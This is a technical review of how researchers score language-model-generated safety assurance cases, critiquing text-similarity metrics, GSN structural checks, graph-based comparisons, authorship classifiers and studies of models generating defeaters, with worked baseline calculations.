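Odu and colleagues call the TF-IDF cosine in their pattern study "semantic similarity" and explain that texts with similar meanings but different wording can still score highly. That can be true of embeddings but not of TF-IDF, which depends only on which words occur. If the two sentences being compared are the whole collection, the contradiction "Hazard H1 has not been eliminated" gets a TF-IDF cosine of 0.85 with the reference, and the paraphrase about the H1 danger gets 0.09. The infusion pump's rise from 0.27 to 0.81 therefore shows that GPT-4o used more of the reference's vocabulary once it had facts from the paper that the reference came from, but not whether it got the meaning right.

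### Why embeddings give high scores to unrelated texts

Embeddings should solve the paraphrase problem, because a network trained on a lot of text learns that "danger" and "hazard" occur in similar contexts. But embeddings have two other weaknesses that matter for assurance cases.

Unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the word vectors produced by BERT and two other models lie in a narrow cone rather than spreading evenly in all directions. Two vectors in a narrow cone have a high cosine similarity whatever the words mean.

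A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the vector for every text is the sum of a part c that all texts share and a part d that is particular to the text. If the particular parts of two texts are at right angles to each other and to c, and have the same length, then

cosine = |c|² / (|c|² + |d|²).

If the shared part is twice as long as the particular part, two texts with nothing else in common score 4/5, or 0.80. A score of 0.89 is then less than halfway from "unrelated" (0.80) to "identical" (1).

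BERT also produces a separate vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, so the user has to combine them to get one vector for a whole document. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, found that averaging BERT's vectors gave poor results for comparing sentences, often worse than averaging vectors from an older and much simpler method. They trained a version of BERT specifically for such comparisons, and most later embedding models follow the same idea.

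Assurance cases make the problem worse because they all contain similar material, such as goals, evidence, hazards and claims that something is acceptably safe. Graydon and Lehman, for example, searched Google for safety cases for PES, which presumably stands for programmable electronic systems. The AI-generated overview treated PES as personal protective equipment and covered masks, gloves and full body suits. Yet most of the overview was ordinary material about claims, evidence and hazard identification, which would match a correct text on the subject quite well.

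Interpreting the similarity score of 0.89 requires knowing how high generated cases score against a reference for a different system. Sivakumar and colleagues' data would allow this to be measured without any new cases, by comparing the 16 generated X-ray cases with the tyre-noise reference and the 16 tyre-noise cases with the X-ray reference. The 0.89 would be a modest result if these mismatched pairs scored 0.85, but a good one if they scored 0.40.

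The second weakness is that embeddings capture negation poorly. Models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "the hazard has been eliminated" appears in much the same contexts as "the hazard has not been eliminated", so the two sentences get similar embeddings. This is useful in a search engine, where someone looking for documents about a hazard wants to see both, but in an assurance case the two sentences call for opposite decisions. Averaging over a long document makes the difference even smaller, since "not" is one token among hundreds.

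Newer embedding models are much better than BERT at many tasks, but they still have this weakness. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested recent general-purpose models and found that they often gave a sentence and its negation similar vectors. Reweighting the entries of those vectors reduced the problem considerably without retraining the models. This suggests that the vectors contain information about negation but that ordinary cosine similarity gives it too little weight. Cao also points out that the right balance between topic and negation depends on the task, so a model that does well on a general benchmark may still be a bad choice for comparing safety claims.

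Anyone who wants to use a newer model can check it in an afternoon by writing a paraphrase and a contradiction of each of twenty goals from real cases, then counting how often the paraphrase scores higher. A model that fails on single sentences won't do better on a whole argument, and one that passes still needs a test on cases like Swapped, where the sentences are unchanged but in the wrong places in the argument.

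### When a similarity score is worth having

Despite these faults, researchers have good reasons to keep using similarity scores. The scores take little effort to compute. Odu and colleagues scored 370 cases on three measures, while their two raters assessed only 40. Unlike human ratings, the scores are also unaffected by fatigue or by knowledge of who wrote the texts. They are repeatable as long as the software is the same, including the library, the settings and the treatment of identifiers and blank lines.

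Similarity scores are also good at flagging gross failures, such as when a model refuses the task, stops halfway, or writes about the wrong system. If the model has a template to follow and the last fifty cases scored between 0.7 and 0.9, someone should check a case that scores 0.1. The check is essential because a case that is better than the reference, such as the one that argues from the physics of the X-ray machine, could also score that low. In the pattern study, every case written from the plain request scored badly, partly because nobody had told the models which pattern the reference followed. Some of those cases did have real faults, such as elements without identifiers or a single symbol for both strategies and solutions, but the similarity scores don't distinguish those faults from a different choice of argument.

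Graydon and Lehman worry that models may have memorised the published references, and low similarity scores can offer some reassurance. If GPT-4o had recited the ACAS Xu case from memory, its fuzzy match score under the plain request would have been close to 1, not 0.04. The low score rules out routine word-for-word recall, which a comparison of characters is well suited to detect, but it doesn't rule out partial memory that only helps once the model sees the pattern.

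The scores are most informative when the author wants the reference's wording. For example, a company may require every case to follow a house template and use the exact names of its hazards and documents, in which case different wording is itself a fault. Comparisons are also safer when only the model or prompt changes and the system, reference and template stay the same, since much of what distorts the score then stays constant. Even so, a difference of 0.02 between two prompts means little unless it is larger than the differences between runs of one prompt.

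A study that reports similarity scores should also report the scores of the unfilled template and of an assurance case for a different system, so that readers can see how high a text can score without any content specific to the system being assessed.

It is often better to show a reviewer where the generated text differs from the reference than to reduce the comparison to a number. "Hazard H1 has been eliminated" and "Hazard H1 has not been eliminated" have a fuzzy match score of 0.94, which looks like success. Calculating that score already locates the four characters the sentences don't share. If a program highlighted those characters, the reviewer would see the word "not" and know at once that the claim had been reversed.

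## Checking the structure of the argument

Word counts ignore the links between elements, so they can't distinguish Swapped from the original X-ray case. Structural checks examine those links. The simplest kind compares a case with the rules of the notation, so it doesn't need a reference case, experts or information about the system. More complex methods compare a case's links with those in a reference, or train a program on the links in many cases.

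### The links that GSN permits

The link rules fit in one small table and come from Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which still seems to be current. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) puts the notation into machine-readable form, and its January 2026 revision still follows Version 3.

| From | To a goal | To a strategy | To a solution | To context, an assumption or a justification |
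|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | SupportedBy | SupportedBy | SupportedBy | InContextOf |
| Strategy | SupportedBy | Not allowed | Not allowed | InContextOf |
| Any other element | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A strategy describes the step from supporting goals to the goal above them, so it can't link directly to a solution. Sivakumar et al. and Odu et al. both extracted link rules from the standard for their experiments, and their lists agree with this table.

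Authors can split a large case into modules. The table then needs more rows, such as one for an "away goal", which repeats a claim from another module. Identifiers only have to be unique within their own module.

### A procedure with seven checks

A program can check whether a case is well-formed as follows.

1. Every element is a goal, strategy, solution, context, assumption or justification.
2. Every element has an identifier, and no two elements share one.
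3. Every link appears in the table above.
4. There are no loops. To test this, delete every element that has no link leading down from it, and repeat. If some elements never disappear, there is a loop among them.
5. Exactly one element has nothing above it, and that element is a goal.
6. No blanks or other marks from a pattern remain.
7. Every goal and every strategy either has a SupportedBy link leading down from it or carries the mark for an undeveloped element.

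Together, these checks guarantee that every path of SupportedBy links down from the top goal ends, because there are no loops, and that it ends at either a solution or an element marked as undeveloped. They also guarantee that following the links up from any element leads to the top goal, so the case contains no disconnected fragments.

Most of these checks apply rules from the standard, but the fifth is stricter. The standard lets a module contain several arguments, each with its own top goal. But in a case with 20 or 30 elements, a second element with nothing above it is more likely to be a stray fragment than a separate argument. The sixth check has an exception for templates that come with a table of data to fill the blanks.

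How useful the checks are depends on the format. In indented text, each line has only one possible parent, so a loop can arise only if an identifier appears twice. Loops are a bigger risk in formats that list links explicitly. *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation of an open-source GSN tool, describes one such format, in which each element has one field for the elements that support it and another for its context.

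The loop check also misses arguments that are circular in meaning. If the top goal of Reworded, "Nothing remains that could make the machine give too high a dose", supported the top goal of the X-ray case, "All causes of overradiation have been eliminated", the claim would support itself, but a program that compares identifiers would find two different goals and no loop.

Yu and colleagues used language models for this, prompting them to look for circular arguments and identical elements. A model might detect the paraphrase, but it might also wrongly flag the two "Testing results" solutions in the original X-ray case as identical.

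### Swapped and Gapped both pass

The original X-ray case has nine elements and eight links. G1 links to C1 and S1, S1 links to G2 and G3, and each of those goals links to two solutions. All eight links are in the table, only G1 has nothing above it, and every goal and strategy has support. The case passes all seven checks, as does Reworded, which has the same links.

Swapped also passes. It moves four solutions, but each is attached to a goal before and after the move. Without the wording, its diagram is identical to the original's, so no check that uses only types and links could distinguish them.

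Gapped has six elements and five links. It also passes, because one supporting goal is enough. A program can't detect that a branch is missing when nothing in the case refers to it.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's review process has five steps: understanding the argument, checking that it is well-formed, checking that it explains enough to follow, criticising it, and auditing the evidence. Gapped has what the standard calls a problem of coverage, as when an argument draws a conclusion about all hazards from evidence for only some of them. Swapped has a problem of relevance. Both faults belong to the criticism step, so the group doesn't expect a syntax check to find them. Criticism takes more effort and knowledge of the field than checking syntax.

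An assurance case can also pass the seven checks with almost no argument. A single goal, "The X-ray machine is safe", passes if it is marked as undeveloped. The same goal also passes if it is supported only by a solution called "Testing results". A study that reports how many generated cases are well-formed should therefore also report how many of their goals are undeveloped.

The standard also has rules about wording, and the original breaks them three times. Two of its goals, "Software operating as intended" and "Timer interlock operating correctly", fail because a goal must be a full sentence. The context, "Identified all causes of overradiation", fails because it is neither a noun phrase nor a sentence. Reworded has no wording faults. Gapped has two, because removing the timer branch also removed one of the badly worded goals, so a score that counted faults would rank it above the original,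 which is complete.

### What formal logic adds

A stricter approach is to translate the content of the case into logic as well as its structure. Odu and colleagues describe a framework by Murugesan and colleagues that turns a case into statements in Prolog, a logic programming language, and checks whether the arguments and evidence are consistent and complete. For the X-ray machine, someone could list two causes, software and timer, and add a rule that every listed cause needs a goal. A program would then reject Gapped. If each document also had a recorded subject, and a rule required evidence to be about the same component as its goal, the program would reject Swapped. But it would not check the list of causes, the recorded subjects, the translation from English, or the rule that working software and a working timer are enough to prevent overradiation. If the author forgot to list the timer,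 the program would accept Gapped. It would also accept a test report without checking that the machine passed the tests. Odu and colleagues also cite Graydon's 2015 survey of twenty studies on formal assurance arguments, most of which speculated about the benefits without demonstrating them.

### Structural faults in generated cases

A syntax check misses serious faults, but it catches real ones. Odu and colleagues manually reviewed their generated cases to explain the low similarity scores, and found the following.

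| Fault | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented element types | "Evidence" alongside "Solution" (GPT-4o, underwater robot); "Inference" (GPT-4 Turbo, infusion pump) | 1 |
| No identifiers | A list of elements without any (GPT-4o, underwater robot) | 2 |
| One symbol for two types | "S" for both strategies and solutions (GPT-4 Turbo, ACAS Xu) | 2, if the full identifiers clash |
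| Many symbols for one type | "su", "sp", "st", "sd", "sn" and "sl" for solutions (GPT-4o, retinal diagnosis) | None |
| No clear hierarchy | Most cases from the plain request | 5, in many cases |
| Repeated goals | The same goal several times, with the same identifier | 2 |
| Leftover pattern marks | Marks for blanks that the model had already filled | 6 |

The first five kinds come from the plain request, which named GSN but didn't explain it. Repeated goals and leftover marks come from the prompts with a pattern. A reader who finds a leftover mark can't tell whether the author finished that part of the argument.

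Odu and colleagues give examples of these faults but describe their frequency only with words such as "some" and "occasionally", so it isn't clear which model made more of them. It would take little effort to run the seven checks on all 370 cases and report how many fail each one. The same program should check the human-written references, since some of them originally had duplicate identifiers too.

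The checks should run on the model's raw output, because converting it to a diagram first may hide faults. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) presents an online tool that converts structured prose into GSN diagrams, and Odu and colleagues used it to help prepare cases for their raters. If a model's output includes an element called "Inference", which GSN does not define, the tool may hide the fault by the way it handles that element.

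A difference in size is harder to classify. For the underwater robot, the reference case has 24 elements, GPT-4o's has 42, and GPT-4 Turbo's has 18. The sizes differ partly because the pattern lets three of its elements repeat, and GPT-4o wrote three copies of each. Odu and colleagues consider GPT-4o's case closer to the reference on this point, although the reference has only one copy of the third element, as does GPT-4 Turbo's case.

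None of these numbers breaks a rule of GSN or of the pattern. The right number of branches depends on facts about the robot, such as how many hazards it faces, and checking syntax or counting elements can't reveal those facts.

Well-formedness will probably become less useful for comparing models. A developer can run the checks automatically, send a faulty draft back to the model, and keep only drafts that pass. This would give a pass rate of nearly 100% without improving the reasoning.

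### Comparing the links with a reference

Another approach measures how much the structures of two cases differ. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) used graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one diagram into another. A change adds, removes or relabels an element, or adds or removes a link.

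If the program uses each element's exact wording as its label, Swapped is two changes from the original X-ray case, because two solutions have to be relabelled. Gapped is six changes away (three elements and three links), and Reworded is nine. Reworded therefore looks the worst, although it is the only version with sound evidence and no missing branch. If the program ignores wording, Reworded and Swapped are both at distance zero from the original.

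Ikhwantri and Marijan used the distance to measure how much a model's repeated attempts differed from one another and from other models' attempts. This shows how consistent the attempts are but not whether they are correct, since a model could leave out the timer every time and still be consistent.

In their 2026 paper, Ikhwantri and Marijan compare generated cases with human-written references in two stages. First, a program pairs elements of the reference with elements of the generated case. Each element can belong to only one pair, and the program chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If H is the number of elements in the reference and M is the number of pairs, then

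node recall = M / H.

Next, the program takes each link in the reference whose two ends both have partners, and looks for a link between those partners in the generated case. Suppose that K links match in this way. Let R be the number of reference links whose ends both have partners, and G the number of generated links whose ends both have partners. Then

edge precision = K / G,

edge recall = K / R,

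and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The formula printed for recall divides by G instead of R, which would make precision and recall equal. Since the reported values differ, this is probably a misprint.

| Generated cases | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 study (32 cases) | 0.990 | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Pattern study (185 cases) | 0.753 | 0.489 | 0.529 | 0.503 |

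Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models reproduce the content of assurance cases more reliably than their structure. The definition of node recall undermines the part of that conclusion about content.

#### Node recall mostly measures size

No similarity score in this method is below zero, so adding a pair never lowers the total. The paper doesn't state a minimum similarity for a pair. Without one, the program can keep pairing elements until one case has none left, however little the paired elements have in common. If it does, node recall is 1 whenever the generated case has at least as many elements as the reference, and otherwise it is the number of generated elements divided by the number of reference elements.

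For example, the human-written tyre-noise case has 14 elements. Compared with the nine-element X-ray reference, it would have a node recall of 9/9, even though it is about a different machine.

The reported values fit this explanation fairly well. In the GPT-4 study, the generated cases average 16.15 elements, more than either reference has. If 31 of the 32 cases were at least as large as their reference and one X-ray case had only six elements, the average node recall would be 0.990.

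In the pattern study, the generated cases average 17.14 elements and the references 24.20, a ratio of 0.71. The reported node recall is slightly higher, at 0.753, which is puzzling because the number of pairs can't exceed the number of generated elements. Even if every reference had only 23 elements, the size of the smallest one in the original study, node recall could average at most 17.14/23, or 0.745. Ikhwantri and Marijan may have averaged over a different set of cases, or averaged each system separately.

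If the published code sets a minimum similarity, that would change the interpretation. But if the average cosine similarities (0.042 and 0.105) were calculated over the chosen pairs, most of those pairs had almost nothing in common, and any strict minimum would have excluded them.

#### What the edge scores depend on

The edge scores are more informative, and they do detect Swapped. The table compares four cases with the original X-ray case. One adds a replacement branch to Gapped, consisting of a goal about compliance with regulations and two supporting documents. Another adds a goal to the original, "The timer passed its tests", between the timer goal and its test results. The calculation assumes that the program uses identifiers to tell the two "Testing results" apart and pairs the missing timer goal with the compliance goal.

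| Version | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gapped | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gapped with a compliance branch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original with an extra goal | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Gapped gets a perfect edge score because its missing elements have no matches, so the calculation excludes their links. Node recall shows that something is missing. But if the model fills the gap with a generic branch of the same shape, both scores are perfect even though the timer is still missing.

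The extra goal improves the argument but lowers the edge score. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends intermediate goals where the step from evidence to a claim is too large. Adding one here removes a direct link that the reference contains, and the method counts that as a loss.

Wrong pairs also lower the edge scores. If the program pairs the timer goal with a goal about staff training, their links will rarely match, even if the generated argument is well organised. A low edge score can therefore come from bad structure, bad pairing, or a different but equally good argument.

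A tree with 16 elements has 15 links and 240 ordered pairs of elements. If the program paired elements at random, a link from the reference would match a link in the tree one time in 16, for a baseline edge recall of about 0.06. The GPT-4 study's 0.167 is above this baseline but still low, and the pattern study's 0.529 is far above it. But most of the cases in the pattern study follow the same pattern as their references, which would raise the edge scores even if the models contributed little.

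GPT-4o added the links to the generated cases after they were written, so the edge F1 of 0.176 in the GPT-4 study reflects how GPT-4o connected another model's sentences. Odu and colleagues had asked their models to show the levels of each case with dashes, so the raw outputs should contain a hierarchy that a simple program could read. Scoring that hierarchy would be a fairer test of the models that wrote the cases.

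### Learning which links are likely

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained graph neural networks to predict links between elements. These networks represent each element by its text and the elements around it. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a network ranks a real link above a pair of elements with no link, so guessing gives 0.5.

The best model scored 0.855 when its training and test cases were all human-written. It scored 0.667 when it trained only on generated cases, which suggests that GPT-4o links elements differently from people. Without the graph component, the model scored 0.677 on human-written cases, so the surrounding elements help.

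In principle, such a program could catch Swapped, because it learns which kinds of evidence usually support which kinds of claim. But a program may score well on this test without learning that. The X-ray case has 64 ordered pairs of elements with no link between them, and in 44 of these a link would break GSN's rules, as a link from a solution to a goal does. If the test's non-links were drawn at random from all 64 pairs, a program that used only the link table would score 0.84. A better test would draw non-links only from pairs that GSN allows to be linked, since the faulty links in Swapped join such pairs.

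### Telling human authors from machines

The same researchers trained programs to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a case. The best ones reached an F1 of 0.984 on a test set of 11 human-written and 61 machine-written cases.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test cases are machine-written. A program that always answered "machine" would be right about all 61 of those and wrong about the 11 others, so its F1 would be

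2 × 61 / (2 × 61 + 11) = 0.92.

Two of the graph-based methods did worse than this, with 0.834 and 0.894. The results are similar for accuracy. Always answering "machine" gives 0.847, and the best programs reached 0.972, which is two mistakes in 72 cases. If both mistakes were on human-written cases, the program recognised 9 of the 11.

The best programs clearly learned something, but it may not have been how to tell human-written cases from machine-written ones. Every machine-written case is in GSN, but only seven of the human-written ones are, so at least 23 of the 30 human-written training cases must be drone safety trees. A program could therefore do well by recognising drones or the tree format. Ikhwantri and Marijan note that their programs might also be detecting traces of the prompt that had GPT-4o add the links. They found that the links affected the programs' decisions much less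 than the text of the elements did, so the classifier is also a weak measure of structure.

A fair test would compare cases written by people and by models for the same systems, in the same format and with their original links. Even a detector that scored perfectly on that test would not measure quality. Swapped and Gapped contain only text from a human-written case, so a good detector should attribute both to a person. The argument from the physics of the X-ray machine is better than the original, and it would be equally good whether an engineer or a model had written it.

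Ikhwantri and Marijan say that their classifier doesn't assess whether an argument is valid. They suggest that it could flag cases for closer inspection, which is reasonable where nobody has recorded who wrote them. They also propose using it to give feedback to a model that writes assurance cases, so that the model's output becomes harder to tell from human work. This is riskier, because the model would be rewarded for imitating whatever the classifier associates with human authors. With this training data, that could mean writing cases that resemble safety trees for drones.

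## Measuring how well doubts are covered

A syntax check can't detect the missing timer in Gapped, but a reviewer would notice it by asking what happens if the timer fails. That question expresses a specific doubt, called a defeater. Several research groups have tried to measure quality by collecting and counting defeaters.

### Three targets for a doubt

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three main types of defeater by what they attack. The examples here are invented doubts about the X-ray case.

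| Type | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The timer doesn't operate correctly, because its switch sticks when hot |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The testers used an older version of the software |
| Undercutting | An inference | Software can operate as intended and still give too high a dose, if the intended dose was wrong |

The undercutting example is the gap that Rushby's test found in the human-written original.

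GSN was designed mainly for positive arguments. Eliminative argumentation, a related notation, puts doubts in their own boxes, with text that usually begins with "Unless". *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as the "absence of doubt" and says it grows as the author eliminates reasons for doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls eliminative argumentation a contrary approach, because it supports the top claim by refuting every reason the claim could be false. The paper's own method starts with a positive argument and then looks for doubts about it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting that search as carefully as engineers document hazards.

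### Answering doubts and raising them

Doubts can serve as a measure in two ways. One is to start with a list of doubts about the system and count how many of them a generated case answers:

coverage = doubts answered / doubts on the list.

In Duan and colleagues' sample figures, the original X-ray case answers 16 of 30 doubts, or 53%. Gapped answers 11 of the same 30, or 37%, so it correctly scores lower than the original. Reworded still scores 53%. Swapped should score badly if the scorer opens the documents and sees that they are about the wrong component. Coverage could therefore rank all four versions sensibly, which neither text similarity nor a syntax check can do.

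The scorer still has to decide what counts as answering a doubt. GPT-4's compliance branch responds to the doubt "Unless the operators don't know the procedures" by citing training records that don't exist. A lenient scorer would accept that as an answer.

The other way is to judge the doubts a model raises about a case that somebody else wrote. This tests the model as a critic, but an excellent critic could still write cases that ignore obvious objections.

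Nobody seems to have published coverage scores for generated cases. The Baidu Apollo study comes closest. Its nine review criteria included the presence of defeaters, but the reviewers applied that criterion to the human-written reference. The experiments with language models described below all test the models' ability to criticize arguments.

Few lists of doubts are public, which is one obstacle to measuring coverage. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched 20 years of literature and often found partial assurance cases that mentioned no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own. They sorted the doubts into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, invalid evidence, and operating conditions that differ from what the author assumed. Such categories could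 help a scorer see that a list has, say, 20 doubts about hardware and none about human error.

### What counts as finding a known doubt

The most widely used list comes from a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. If the particle beam becomes unstable, the system has to divert it into a graphite block before it damages the machine. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how four engineers wrote the case from public documents in about 92 working days. The case has 506 elements, of which 105 are defeaters.

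Researchers can take an assurance case with known doubts, remove them, show a model the rest, and count how many of the doubts it recovers. Early trials on two systems in 2024 found that language models could recover known doubts and propose feasible new ones. The share recovered depends heavily on what counts as a match. A scorer might grade each known doubt as completely matched, partly matched or not matched.

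For example, one claim in the collider case is that a signal to dump the beam will arrive in less than 100 microseconds. The engineers recorded four doubts about it: damage to the loop that carries the signal, slow transmission, a power failure in a controller, and late notice from the monitors that detect beam loss. Suppose a model proposes only one doubt, "Unless the signal doesn't arrive in time". This partly matches all four, so the model has found 100% of the known doubts if partial matches count and 0% if they don't. But the proposed doubt only denies the claim, so an engineer would learn nothing from it.

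### GPT-4 Turbo and 20 missing doubts

Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) began *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* by asking the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. For some questions, the model had to give a sample claim with a defeater. It could choose a claim that was easy to doubt, so a good score on those questions doesn't show that it can find problems in somebody else's argument.

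For their next, more realistic experiment, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues used eight fragments of the collider case and one of an air traffic control case (*Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*). The fragments originally contained 20 doubts, of which 16 were rebutting, two undermining and two undercutting. Most describe equipment failures, such as a magnet losing power. An ordinary safety analysis should also find many of these. Graydon and Lehman ask whether a search for defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces it, and at what cost.

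GPT-4 Turbo received each fragment without its doubts, using four different prompts. All four explained the notation and asked the model to reason step by step. Some added a one-line example that pairs the claim "Light turns on" with the doubt "Unless the bulb is defective", and some added facts about the system. Two assessors rated how reasonable the results were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Prompt included | Fuzzy match | BLEU | Cosine | Reasonability |
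|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither example nor facts | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Facts | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The prompt with the highest fuzzy match score produced the doubts that assessors rated worst. Its average rating of 4.72 is consistent with 18 scores, one per fragment from each assessor. If so, at least 13 of them were 5, or "unreasonable". BLEU's ranking was closer to the assessors', with only the top two prompts reversed.

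The light bulb example helped a lot, perhaps because it showed the model what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Facts about the system improved the ratings when the example was left out but lowered them when it was included. With only nine fragments, that pattern could easily be chance. Agreement between the assessors was 0.54 (kappa).

Text similarity is a poor substitute for counting how many known doubts a model finds. The researchers had a list of 20 known doubts but didn't report how many GPT-4 Turbo found.

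### Specific doubts that are still wrong

People who know the system can also judge the doubts. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 171 doubts about the collider case and a case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The developers of each case confirmed 25% of them as reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument.

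Viger (2025) gave more detail in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. Three reviewers assessed whether each doubt specified what was wrong, where in the case the problem was, and why it mattered. About 52% of the doubts were concrete on all three points. About 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate user study, eight practitioners worked on assurance cases using the tool and added about 32% of its doubts to their cases.

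Viger treats being informative as necessary but not sufficient. One of the talk's examples is a doubt that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims in the cruise control case. This is probably true of every assurance case, and it gives an engineer nothing to investigate. The other example, which an engineer can check by looking up claim 3150, is that the case doesn't consider incorrect inputs from sensors. This could undermine the claim because the test objectives would then be incomplete.

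The engineer may check the doubt and find that it is wrong because another branch deals with sensor errors. The doubt "The timer's battery could run down, which would defeat G3, because nobody has tested it at low charge" is concrete, but worthless if the timer has no battery. The published percentages suggest that concrete doubts are often wrong. If, of the 171 doubts, 52% were concrete and the developers confirmed 25%, at least half of the concrete doubts went unconfirmed, even if every confirmed doubt was concrete.

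How much this matters depends on how much harm a bad doubt does. Viger argues that an invented doubt leads to too much caution, rather than to false confidence and danger. The practitioners also found the doubts clear and easy to review, especially as a check after their own first pass. This is a good argument for using models as critics before using them as authors. But at a confirmation rate of 25%, developers read three unconfirmed doubts for every confirmed one. Bloomfield listed distraction and "swamping" among the drawbacks of the doubts that two models proposed. False confidence is also possible, because a case that records answers to 100 trivial doubts looks thoroughly examined.

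### A classifier that nearly always gives the top score

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to replace the human reviewers with a program. They used the data from the study of the collider and the cruise control, which contains 172 doubts by their count. Two reviewers had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each doubt as 0 (absent or non-compliant), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Agreement between the two reviewers, measured by kappa, was low.

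| Case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

For the "why" of the cruise control doubts, the reviewers gave the same score 56% of the time, when chance alone would produce 57%.

The program works in four steps.

1. BERT turns the text of each doubt into an embedding.
2. A classifier predicts the scores for "what" and "why" from the embedding.
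3. The program draws the assurance case as a graph and calculates four features: whether the doubt refers to a real element, and how similar its text is to that element, to the path leading down to that element from the top claim, and to the case as a whole.
4. Another classifier combines these features with the earlier predictions.

A simple text search can identify where a doubt applies. All four graph features measure the doubt's location and wording, and none measures whether it is correct. A doubt about a battery that the timer doesn't have would therefore score well if it cited G3 and used the word "timer".

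Rohlinger and colleagues trained the classifiers mainly on doubts that the two reviewers had scored alike, which left 32 doubts for cruise control and 42 for the collider. They tested the classifiers on doubts where the reviewers disagreed. Their recommended version, which uses a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) at both stages, had an average F1 of 0.84.

The test seems to accept an answer that matches either reviewer, which makes that number less impressive. For the "what" of the collider doubts, one classifier matched one reviewer 49% of the time and the other 80%, but its overall figure was 91%. Neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why" in the test sets whose scores the paper lists, so whenever they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, and both answers counted as correct.

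The researchers tried several corrections for the shortage of low scores in the training data, but they didn't report a baseline that gives every doubt the same score. It is easy to work out. Let p be the proportion of test doubts for which 2 counts as correct. The paper averages its results over the possible scores, weighted by how common each one is, so a program that always answers 2 has

precision = p², recall = p, F1 = 2p² / (1 + p).

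If p is 0.92, these are 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88, which are exactly the published results of the simplest classifier, a logistic regression, for the "why" of the cruise control doubts. The classifier's other three sets of results also fit the formula, so it apparently gave every doubt the same score.

| F1 for | Recommended version | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, what | 0.81 | 0.71 |
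| Cruise control, why | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Collider, what | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Collider, why | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The recommended version beats a constant answer by about 0.01 on average. Its F1 against individual reviewers ranges from 0.43 to 0.69.

The paper also reports that the program improved agreement by about 40%. On the test doubts, the two reviewers' kappa for "why" was −0.50 for cruise control and −0.40 for the collider, while the program's kappa with each reviewer was between −0.09 and 0.10. But the reviewers' kappas are so low because the researchers selected doubts on which the reviewers disagreed. A program that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with everyone, so it would have improved agreement by about as much.

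The program clearly beat the constant answer only on the "what" of the cruise control doubts. Its kappa there was 0.34 with both reviewers, so it may have learned something about what makes a doubt specific. Elsewhere it mostly learned the reviewers' habit of giving a 2. It gave this top score to 40 of 42 doubts for the "why" of cruise control, and to 47 and 46 of 50 for the collider. Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their logistic regressions favour the most common score.

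A better target would be whether the developers confirmed a doubt. The earlier study collected those judgments, which are closer to what an engineer wants to know. If 25% of the 171 were confirmed, there would be only about 43 confirmed doubts to learn from, so a fair test would need more systems, including some the program hadn't seen in training.

### Nobody knows how many doubts there are

Measuring coverage requires a complete list of doubts, and nobody can be sure their list is complete. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, an early proposal to have models raise doubts, notes that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant doubt.

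The collider study shows how a score can be high even when doubts have been missed. The engineers who wrote the case calculated that they had identified 94% of the relevant doubts, or 102 / (102 + 6). Three senior CERN experts identified the six misses when they reviewed the case. Two were doubts that the engineers had listed but dismissed as irrelevant, three were claims that the experts turned into doubts, and one was new. The denominator of 108 therefore contains only doubts that someone had written down. If the experts had skimmed the case and found nothing to change, the score would have been 100%.

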